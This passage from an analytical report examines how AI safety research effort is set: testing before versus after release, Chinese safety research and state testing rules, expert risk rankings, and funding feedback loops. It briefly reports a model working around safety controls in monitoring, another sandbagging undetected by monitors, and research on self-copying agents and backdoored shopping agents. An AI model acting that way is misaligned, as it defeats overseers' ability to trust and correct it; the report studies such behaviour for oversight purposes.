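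The study by Reuel and colleagues covers seven subjects that developers can often assess without knowing how people will use a model, including bias, privacy leaks, unequal performance and environmental costs. If developers wait until after release to assess these, a model with 100 million users that treats one in 10,000 unfairly will harm 10,000 people before anyone measures the problem. Only the developer can report reliably on some of the seven subjects, such as energy use or the working conditions of data labelers. In interviews, developers told the researchers that they give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or the law requires them. This suggests companies decide what to report based on incentives as well as severity.

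The argument would also be stronger if companies studied the other harms closely after release, but Strauss and colleagues found that few company papers did so. OpenAI continues to check its general safety categories once a model is in use, but it stresses monitoring for misalignment most, so misalignment gets attention both before and after release. It now monitors all of Astra's use of tools outside the company for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power.

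There is a good reason to do both, because testing before release can miss rare behaviour. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it:

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

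The real chance could be even higher if the model recognises the test. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so without the monitors noticing.

For the most capable models, waiting until release may also be too late. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous as soon as a company's staff start running it. For this reason, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra's internal use, and the company paused work on the model that didn't yet meet them.

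## Does Chinese AI safety research cover different risks from Western research?

Chinese and Western researchers study many of the same technical problems, such as attacks on chatbots and testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. But Chinese researchers have published less on interpretability, and the Chinese government makes companies test for politically unacceptable content. Any comparison is rough, because nobody seems to have classified Chinese and Western papers using the same list of risks.

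China is still a useful comparison because its researchers work with similar models under a very different government. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. If research priorities shift the same way in both places, the technology is a likelier cause than political framing in London or Washington. If they shift differently, the cause may be institutional, such as who pays researchers and what the law requires. But the two cases aren't independent, because Chinese researchers read Western papers and publish at the same conferences. A Western research trend can therefore spread to China without any new evidence of danger.

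### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, uses "AI safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Its count of papers excludes security topics such as the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The count includes research on misuse of AI for cyber attacks and weapons, and on attacks that make a model fail, both of which could count as safety or security.

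A search of Chinese titles for AI *anquan* will return all of this work, so it overstates the amount that an English speaker would call safety research. Searching English translations for "safety" leads to an undercount. AI Safety in China (2026), Concordia's newsletter, translated a standards committee's priorities for the year, which include both "agent safety" and "AI application security". The English search would find only the first, although the Chinese original presumably uses *anquan* for both. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids choosing between "safety" and "security" by using both in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

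The ambiguity also makes it hard to tell whether companies have promised to address catastrophic risk, political content, or both. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version called "AI safety and security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the pledge as evidence that Chinese developers share Western concerns about catastrophic risk. China Media Project disagrees, pointing out that ten of the 17 companies also contributed to government standards that put political content first.

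Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for "safety" and "security", so an ordinary Chinese translation wouldn't show that Britain had changed its institute's name from one to the other. This helps a study of framing, because Chinese officials can't signal new priorities by switching terms and a change has to appear in the risks they list. The meaning of *anquan* can still change, however. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, argues that Chinese policy documents now use it to cover some existential risks as well.

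### China's share of the papers

ETO, the Georgetown group, publishes the longest data series by country. Its broad definition of safety includes fairness and explainable models. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* updated the first edition with another year of data. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO's figures for the share of each country's AI research that was about safety.

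| Measure | Years | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety papers, first edition | 2017–2022 | 12% | 40% |
| Share of safety papers, update | 2018–2023 | 12% | 30% |
| Share of most-cited safety papers, first edition | 2017–2022 | 20% | 58% |
| Share of most-cited safety papers, update | 2018–2023 | 18% | 44% |
| Safety's share of the country's own AI papers | 2017–2021 | 1% | 5% |

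China came second to the United States in safety papers, although ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that China leads the world in AI research as a whole. The last row is the fairest comparison because it uses one database and one definition for both countries, but its data end before ChatGPT's release.

The drop in the American share from 40% to 30% more likely reflects a change in ETO's data or classifier than a real decline. Five of the six years are the same in both editions, so a real drop that large would mean that only about one in seven of the newly added papers had an American author.

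ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese, which lowers China's count. In the update, China has about 5,400 papers and the United States about 13,500. Closing that gap would require three uncounted Chinese papers for every two in the database. The omission explains the 1% figure even less well, because ETO also leaves out Chinese-only papers on other AI topics. It would explain that figure only if Chinese researchers were much more likely to publish in Chinese on safety than on other AI topics.

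A newer count suggests that China has overtaken the United States in papers on "responsible AI", a category that covers privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to find these papers at six conferences.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 322 | 812 |
| United States | 788 | 394 |
| All countries | 1,278 | 1,521 |

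CIW interprets this as a structural shift in Chinese research, but the numbers look odd because the American count fell by exactly half in a year when the total grew by 19%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. But in 2024 China already published 17.8% of the world's AI papers against America's 7.3%, and it was still far behind in safety papers. Papers with authors in several countries count for each country, so a change in how Stanford HAI credits them could have caused much of the swing. Until somebody rules that out, the 2025 figures are poor evidence that China does more safety research than the United States.

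### What Chinese researchers work on

Toner and Acharya used citation clusters to compare research by topic up to 2020, with the same definitions for every country. They found that robustness research grew rapidly in both China and the United States between 2018 and 2020, though American papers were still clearly ahead. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. They suggest that Europe did well partly because of its 2016 privacy law, which may give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If so, Europe's lead over China came partly from a difference in law rather than a different view of the danger.

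Concordia's count is narrower and more recent. Its 2024 report covers only papers and preprints on large models or AI for scientific research, released since April 2023 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The average rose from six papers a month to nearly 15 over the last six months of the period. Concordia's July 2026 report counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

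Output has therefore roughly quadrupled in two years, though the later figures are for single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet. Western-led conferences saw a similar surge in safety papers from 2023. The similar timing suggests that researchers everywhere were responding to the arrival of capable chatbots, but the conference counts include Chinese papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

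In 2024, Concordia found that alignment was the most common topic and that interpretability was relatively rare. The other topics would be familiar to a Western researcher:

- **Attack and defence:** Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI used altered images to attack Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. A team from Peking University and WeChat planted hidden triggers in AI shopping agents.
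- **Alignment training:** Several groups worked on making models forget dangerous material, and others adapted Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.
- **Severe risks:** One test from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has more than 200 questions in categories that include biological and chemical harm, cyber attack and psychological manipulation. Another, from Tianjin University, looks for power-seeking.
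- **Values:** Shanghai AI Lab also built a test that combines standard measures of harmlessness with Chinese values such as harmony.

Concordia counted few Chinese interpretability papers partly because it excluded research on smaller models, which it acknowledges makes up much of China's interpretability work. But Toner and Acharya found the same shortage without excluding small models, so the shortage was probably real, at least at first.

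Concordia's categories may also make Chinese research look more Western than it is, because they are based on the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. Papers on a distinctively Chinese concern would either be put in one of his categories or be left out of the count. Concordia published its list of papers, so someone could sort them using Silva and Oduro's definitions to make the Chinese and worldwide percentages comparable.

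The number of leading groups is harder to interpret than the number of papers. Concordia identified 11 in 2024 and 28 in 2026. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers. If the rule stayed the same, existing groups would have crossed the threshold just by publishing more. It is also unclear which groups count as Chinese. The 11 groups included Microsoft's research laboratory in China, and Concordia notes that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did its relevant research in the United States.

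### What the government makes companies test

A company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching it. Standards it released in March 2025 list 31 main risks. Some match international concerns, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

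China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped to write, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. It then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts, while Alibaba's named some and added similar praise. The answers are consistent with the standard, though the test was only one question.

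The MIT list of risks has no category that fits these tests well. A coder could classify them as protection against toxic content because they are meant to stop a chatbot from producing forbidden statements. But China Media Project argues that helping an authoritarian government shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk, so a dataset that followed this view would count the same tests as a harm.

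According to AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*, the filing process covers politics but also tests for discrimination, which most Western frontier safety frameworks leave out. Chinese law therefore requires some pre-release testing that Western companies treat as optional, though the reasons have little to do with how dangerous the models are.

Other official work has focused on everyday failures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that a new state-led benchmark would address data leaks and hallucinations. CAICT, a state think tank for the technology industry, had already tested 15 models and found hallucination rates above 10% in all of them.

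### Who tests for severe risks?

In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, though China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Much of the published testing comes from state-backed laboratories. By the end of 2024, Concordia had recorded over 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for severe risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia released a framework for managing such risks, along with test results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the tests as building on best practices used elsewhere, so the laboratory's choice of risks depends partly on Western companies'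 choices.

Concordia now also monitors models. In May 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Much of what English speakers know about Chinese safety research depends on this one organisation's judgement, because Concordia counts the papers, helps write the frameworks and runs some of the tests.

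Companies publish much less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. These figures count only published results. Companies have to test public chatbots before filing them, and they may also test for severe risks privately. The study includes every release, however minor, so its figures can't be compared with the detailed system cards that American companies write for their best models.

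Companies' safety promises are also a poor guide to what testing they do. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge but was missing from an expanded version in July 2025.

### Which came first?

| Date | Researchers | Officials and standards bodies |
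|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About six papers a month from April | China signs the Bletchley Declaration in November |
| 2024 | Nearly 15 papers a month by spring, with tests for weapons misuse and power-seeking | First AI Safety Governance Framework, September |
| Early 2025 | Papers on controlling AI that surpasses people | Severe risks enter plans for technical standards; the Politburo studies AI |
| July–November 2025 | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia publish their framework and results | Second version of the governance framework; CAICT ranks loss of control below other risks |
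| 2026 | 57 papers in April | New safety standards group in March; third version of the framework in September |

Official statements about AI safety and research on it both increased at about the same time. At Bletchley, China's vice minister of science stressed keeping AI under human control, and the number of Chinese safety papers more than doubled over the following months. The increase could have been a response to politics, better models or both. A few papers had come out before the summit, so official interest didn't create the field.

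The order is clearer for detailed testing, where researchers moved before official standards did. Researchers were publishing tests for severe risks in 2024, while official standards still contained little about them in late 2025. That autumn, AI Safety in China reported that a new standard for AI emergencies mentioned severe risks only briefly, while researchers were measuring whether AI agents could copy themselves.

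The governance framework is the main official document that names such risks, but it isn't a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator has been slow to issue new binding rules and has kept its influence through yearly updates by TC260, a national standards committee. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interviewee said official thinking had changed largely in response to the technology, and partly because groups inside China had raised the issue with leaders. According to the interviewee, the government was now considering severe risks but had not settled on a view of them.

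In a rare published ranking of risks in November 2025, CAICT acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control but gave this medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, AI Safety in China reported. By September 2026, the regulator was flagging both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Concordia's worse test results had come out a month earlier, which is consistent with the regulator having revised its view of the risks. But President Xi was also preparing to discuss AI with President Trump that month, which had made the topic more prominent.

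Some of the same people now do the research and help write the standards. In 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Researchers at the lab co-author about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's count. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating severe risks. By May, the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Zhou's position gives researchers a direct way to influence official priorities, but the lab depends on the state, so the state can also influence the researchers.

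Chinese officials can worry about losing control of AI without supporting a slowdown. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) notes that Xi said in September that AI must stay under human control, while his foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers with that view could fund plenty of work on agent safety and very little on whether to build the most capable systems.

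### Other reasons for the pattern

Chinese researchers may study certain topics because Western papers made them popular. When a well-known American paper introduces a new attack or benchmark, a team anywhere can extend it and publish quickly. Researchers in both countries could therefore end up studying similar topics even if neither group had reassessed the risks. Someone could test this by dating the first Western and Chinese papers on each topic and checking whether the Chinese ones cite the Western ones. Topics that appeared independently in both countries would be better evidence that the technology itself had prompted the work.

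Employers and funders also affect which risks researchers study. Of Concordia's 28 leading groups, 20 are at universities, where careers usually depend on publications. An attack with a measurable success rate makes a better conference paper than a long, uncertain project on keeping a misaligned model under control. In the West, foundations pay for some of that slower work. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino's argument that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs.

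Foreign philanthropists can't easily fill the gap. Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account. Scientific research in China received 14.6 billion yuan in donations in 2023, but nobody has published how much domestic donors gave to AI safety.

Limited computing power could also steer researchers towards work that needs less of it. According to CIW, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. That ratio exaggerates the gap because it omits Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A shortage of computing power would explain why Chinese interpretability researchers often use small models, but not why they published fewer interpretability papers before 2020,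 when much of that research needed far less computing power than it does now.

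## Does research effort match the risks that experts rank highest?

Research effort only partly matches the risks that experts rank highest. In the largest recent survey, experts ranked five of 24 AI risks as the most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive races between developers, concentrated power, and false information. Companies test heavily for the first two, but races and concentrated power get much less attention. That gap could still be sensible, because a ranking of risks by severity doesn't show where additional funding would do the most good.

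### The largest ranking

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. Of 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. Among the 826 people who were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, so the team could not calculate a response rate for them, and volunteers may worry about AI more than most experts do.

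The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The severity score is the average level, weighted by likelihood. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five levels 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so the score is

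$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order of these five means little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the margins of error for the chance of catastrophe overlap.

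The severity score also understates rare disasters. Each level stands for financial losses roughly a hundred times larger than the level below, but the score treats the levels as evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, such as a loss of $1–100 million, scores 3. A risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm also scores 3, although its expected loss is at least $50 billion. This matters for misalignment, which is outside the top five by severity. The experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, a higher chance than they gave false information.

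### Other panels, other questions

Three other publications from 2025 and 2026 list priorities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical research topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence on AI risks, written for governments. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a similar review, with contributors mostly from Chinese companies and institutions.

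| Source | Who took part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 invited researchers (10%) | Would solving this greatly reduce severe harm, and would $10 million over two years achieve much? | Top five: predicting new abilities, CBRN tests, tests for deception and persuasion, monitoring AI agents, cyber tests |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 100 experts, without a survey | What is known about risks at the frontier of AI? | Eight risks grouped by cause, from cyberattacks to effects on jobs |
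| World Internet Conference | About 60 organisations, without a survey | Which risks are most pressing now? | Misuse and crime, false or manipulated information, failures of critical systems |

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each topic's average score for importance by its average for tractability, both out of 5. The top topic, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. But only three people rated its importance, and a 4 from any one of them would have moved it to third place. The team mainly invited researchers who had written leading papers on each topic and encouraged them to rate only topics they knew, so many were probably judging their own field.

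The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly because a United Nations panel would cover broader concerns. The report's scope narrowed, but no one revised an estimate of these risks, so the change in chapters is not evidence that experts had become less worried about bias.

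The World Internet Conference's contributors ranked risks by urgency rather than severity. They put risks that already cause harm at the top and said that catastrophic risks needed more study because their triggers are poorly understood. They also excluded military AI, while the Delphi survey's weapons category includes autonomous weapons. The two lists could therefore differ even if the same people had written both.

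Some of the same people worked on these lists of risks, so when the lists agree, they provide less confirmation than lists from separate panels would. Malcolm Murray, of SaferAI, led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report, contributed to the World Internet Conference's review and co-authored the Delphi study. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, co-led the conference's review and also co-authored the Delphi study.

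### How much the panel matters

Even within the Delphi survey, different experts rated different risks. Only 34 rated environmental harm, while 163 rated lack of transparency. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, a small group of them could raise a risk's ranking.

The survey partly checked this by also asking all the experts, whatever their speciality, to choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%, so these two rank high on both questions. But overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds, or cared about something the severity scale didn't measure.

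Professional forecasters tend to give lower probabilities than subject experts. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. Some of that difference comes from the definition, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths rather than one million. Earlier surveys mostly asked about AI as a whole, so they don't show which AI risks people considered worst. For example, in a tournament published in 2023, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at about 0.4%.

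Saeri and colleagues did not report their survey by profession, so the results don't show whether machine learning, policy and ethics researchers rank the risks differently. The ranking mostly reflects the views of people outside the companies that do the testing. Of the participants who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% at frontier AI companies. Neither survey included a question about how neglected each risk was.

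### How to compare a ranking with an allocation

Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If $n$ categories have no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between category $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented:

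| Category | Severity score | Rank | Papers | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4.1 | 1 | 120 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Misalignment | 3.8 | 2 | 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Structural risk | 3.5 | 3 | 20 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Bias | 2.9 | 4 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

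Five categories are too few to say much about agreement, even though a correlation of 0.6 looks fairly good. Of the 120 possible ways to order the categories, 21 would give a correlation at least that high, so a random order would do at least this well about one time in six.

The measure also ignores the size of the differences. If misalignment had 3,000 papers instead of 300, $\rho$ would still be 0.6, although its share of the papers would rise from half to over 90%. The result also depends on the choice of categories, since splitting misuse into weapons, cyberattacks and fraud would change both rankings. When categories tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

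### What American state committees worry about

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks that policymakers name with those in the research literature. They searched for official AI committees in all 50 American states and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. One researcher matched every risk in those reports to the 24 subdomains of MIT's AI risk repository, consulting the others when unsure. The team then compared the share of reports that named each risk with the share of the repository's 65 research documents that did, counting a passing mention the same as a whole chapter.

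These were the five gaps that the team found statistically notable:

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0 of 18 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 3 of 18 |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 1 of 18 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 9 of 18 |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 9 of 18 |

Because the test for individual gaps was lenient and was applied to 24 risks, chance alone could produce a few gaps. But chance is very unlikely to explain the result on misalignment. If each of the 18 committees had a 48% chance of naming misalignment, the probability that none would is about 1 in 130,000.

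The comparison favours the research documents, because the repository includes them for their classifications of AI risk. They list 8.5 of the 24 risks on average, compared with 6.0 for the state reports, so most risks would appear less often in the state reports even if the committees and researchers had the same priorities. This makes the last two rows of the table more striking, since the committees named those risks more often despite naming fewer overall.

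### A rough comparison with real data

No dataset sorts money, papers or tests into the 24 subdomains. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, MIT's Thompson listed information on what AI laboratories and governments do about each risk as still missing. The closest substitute is the share of documents that name each risk, which measures attention rather than effort. The table below ranks the five most severe Delphi risks by their chance of causing a catastrophe, because three of them tie on severity.

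| Risk | Expert rank | Research documents | Rank | State reports | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1 | 25% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 2 | 57% | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Concentration of power | 3 | 41% | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 4 | 19% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| False information | 5 | 37% | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The correlation with the experts' ranking is 0.2 for the research documents and about −0.4 for the state reports. A random order would reach 0.2 or higher about 39% of the time, so neither figure is evidence of a relationship. All five risks also come from the top of the experts' list, so the comparison can't show whether researchers pay less attention to lower-ranked risks. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could repeat the calculation for all 24 risks.

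Evidence about actual work is patchier but suggests a clearer pattern. Companies' tests before release focus mainly on dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and most of Britain's new "AI security" money goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. Misalignment takes up more of Anthropic's September system card than any other risk, though experts did not rank it among the five most severe. The match is weaker for false information, since Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on misinformation. Anthropic's card has no section on concentrated power, and in its framework OpenAI asks for research on AI races but not for systematic tests.

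Research effort therefore matches the experts' ranking best for risks that testers can look for in a single model. Races and concentrated power arise from what companies and governments do, so testing a model cannot rule them out.

### Why a gap can be rational

Suppose that risk $i$ is expected to cause harm $H_i$, and that one more million dollars would prevent a fraction $r_i$ of it. The money prevents

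$$H_i \times r_i$$

and a funder who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should choose the risk for which this product is largest. With invented numbers, if weapons have an expected harm of 100 and the next million prevents 1% of it, the gain is 1. If accidents between AI agents have an expected harm of 30 and the next million prevents 5%, the gain is 1.5. The million should go to the smaller risk.

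The fraction $r_i$ usually falls as total spending by all funders grows, because they use up the best opportunities. Once a government puts £100 million into biosecurity, a foundation may achieve more elsewhere. Founders Pledge gave roughly this reason for its grants for testing manipulation. One funder's grants could therefore correlate negatively with the experts' ranking even if the world's total spending were ideal. The comparison should cover all funders together, though even then a perfect match isn't the goal.

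State committees may also have good reason to leave misalignment to the federal government and the companies. A state government can do little to stop an AI system from pursuing its own goals, but it can check whether the software its agencies buy works equally well for everyone. The choice of advisers might also explain why the committees ignored misalignment. In New Jersey, 19 of the committee's 35 outside contributors came from industry and only three from civic groups. But industry influence doesn't obviously explain why half of the reports raised unequal performance, a problem that embarrasses companies.

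This argument can excuse any allocation, because anyone can say afterwards that a neglected problem was intractable. It is convincing only if the estimates of tractability were made before the funding was allocated, and few estimates are available. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about tractability.

Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated eight topics as very important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Some of these topics involved securing the hardware and software that AI runs on, and others understanding how models reason. They may still deserve substantial funding, because a project may achieve almost nothing with $10 million but a great deal with $200 million if most of the cost is in building something that works only when complete. For the security topics, O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger and longer programmes.

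Experts in the Delphi survey also estimated each risk on the assumption that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Under that assumption, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, the largest proportional fall among the top risks with published figures. The estimate for concentration of power fell from 18% to 11%. One expert quoted in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk".

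These experts evidently didn't consider races hopeless, so intractability is a weak reason to neglect them. But each expert imagined a different set of measures, and the most effective may be laws or international agreements, which depend more on political effort than on research grants and wouldn't appear in a count of papers.

### What would still point to framing

Framing is a plausible explanation when two risks have similar expert ratings, tractability and funding from others, but a funder gives far more to the one that fits its current vocabulary. An experiment would be more convincing. A funder could send reviewers the same proposal, described as "AI safety" to a randomly chosen half and as "AI security" to the rest. If the two groups' average scores differed by more than chance would explain, the label would be responsible.

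Another sign would be funding shifting to match a new slogan while expert ratings stayed the same. Checking for that requires surveying the same experts repeatedly over time, but the three Delphi rounds all took place within three months.

If funders that use very different vocabularies neglect the same risk, framing is probably not the main reason. AI races get little attention both from companies that talk about "safety" and from government bodies that talk about "security", which suggests that the difficulty of testing for them matters more than either word. The evidence on concentrated power is less clear. Humanity AI's headings, such as democracy and work, largely cover structural risks of that kind, but its founders may have chosen those words because they already cared about such harms. The headings therefore don't show that framing shaped their priorities.

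## Do funded risk categories produce the evidence that keeps them funded?

To some extent they do. A funder who pays for tests of one risk learns more about that risk than about others, and can easily mistake the extra findings for a sign of greater danger. Research on AI and biological weapons shows some signs of this, since attention to the topic didn't fall after the largest laboratory trial found no significant effect. But companies have also dropped topics that produced findings and started testing for harms that hardly anyone had paid to study.

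### How the loop would work

1. A government, company or foundation names a risk category.
2. Funders pay researchers to test for that risk.
3. The researchers publish findings.
4. The authors of official reports cite the findings.
5. Officials cite the reports when they set the next budget.

This cycle could occur without anyone acting in bad faith, because researchers apply for the grants that funders offer and officials can only cite evidence that exists. *Whose Safety?* describes part of the cycle, in which companies build tests for the risks in their safety frameworks and the tests then influence which research gets funded and published. Silva and Oduro assert this link but don't test it.

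Suppose two risks are equally serious. A funder spends £80 million studying risk A and £20 million studying risk B, and every £1 million produces one finding.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £80 million | £20 million |
| Findings | 80 | 20 |
| Findings per £1 million | 1 | 1 |

An official who looks only at the number of findings will conclude that risk A is four times as worrying and keep the 80–20 funding split. Next year's findings will again split 80 to 20 and seem to confirm the decision. But dividing the findings by the funding shows that both risks yield one finding per £1 million, so the higher count for A is not evidence that it is more worrying.

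Findings per pound can mislead too. Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so research on a neglected risk may look unusually productive. The ratio also counts all findings equally, even though one finding that a model could help start a pandemic matters more than 50 findings that it can be rude. It is a useful check on arguments based on the number of findings, but funders shouldn't use it to set budgets.

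### The parallel in predictive policing

Police forces have had the same problem with software that predicts where crime will happen. The software recommends patrols where the records show the most crime, officers record the crimes they see there, and those records feed the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a Pólya urn model to explain why more data doesn't correct the error.

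The urn holds red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. This is like sending an officer to a neighbourhood and recording a crime there. If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, and the urn starts with $n_r$ red and $n_b$ black balls, the share of red balls settles at a random value $x$ drawn from a beta distribution:

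$$x \sim \text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$$

With eight red balls and two black ones, the final share of red is 80% on average. The chance that black ends up in the majority is

$$P(x < 0.5) = \frac{9+1}{2^9} \approx 2\%$$

So the neighbourhood that starts with more records will almost certainly keep more of the patrols, although both have the same amount of crime.

The urn model fails differently when crime rates differ. If one neighbourhood has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the police eventually send every patrol to the second. A funder who divides each year's budget in proportion to last year's findings would make a similar mistake. If risk B starts with 20% of the money and yields 10% more findings per pound than risk A, B's funding would take 15 years to overtake A's, and after another 15 years B would have 81% of the money. The rule would correct B's initial underfunding very slowly and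 then overfund it.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols using drug crime estimates for Oakland, California. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it eventually sent the whole force to a district that should have received 57% of it. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

Their remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight the more heavily police patrol the area. In the funding example, this means comparing findings per pound of funding.

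Unlike a police patrol, which can only add crimes to the record, a good experiment in AI research can show that a danger is smaller than people feared. If funders respond to such results, the loop between funding and evidence can correct itself.

### From a list of dangers to a biology budget

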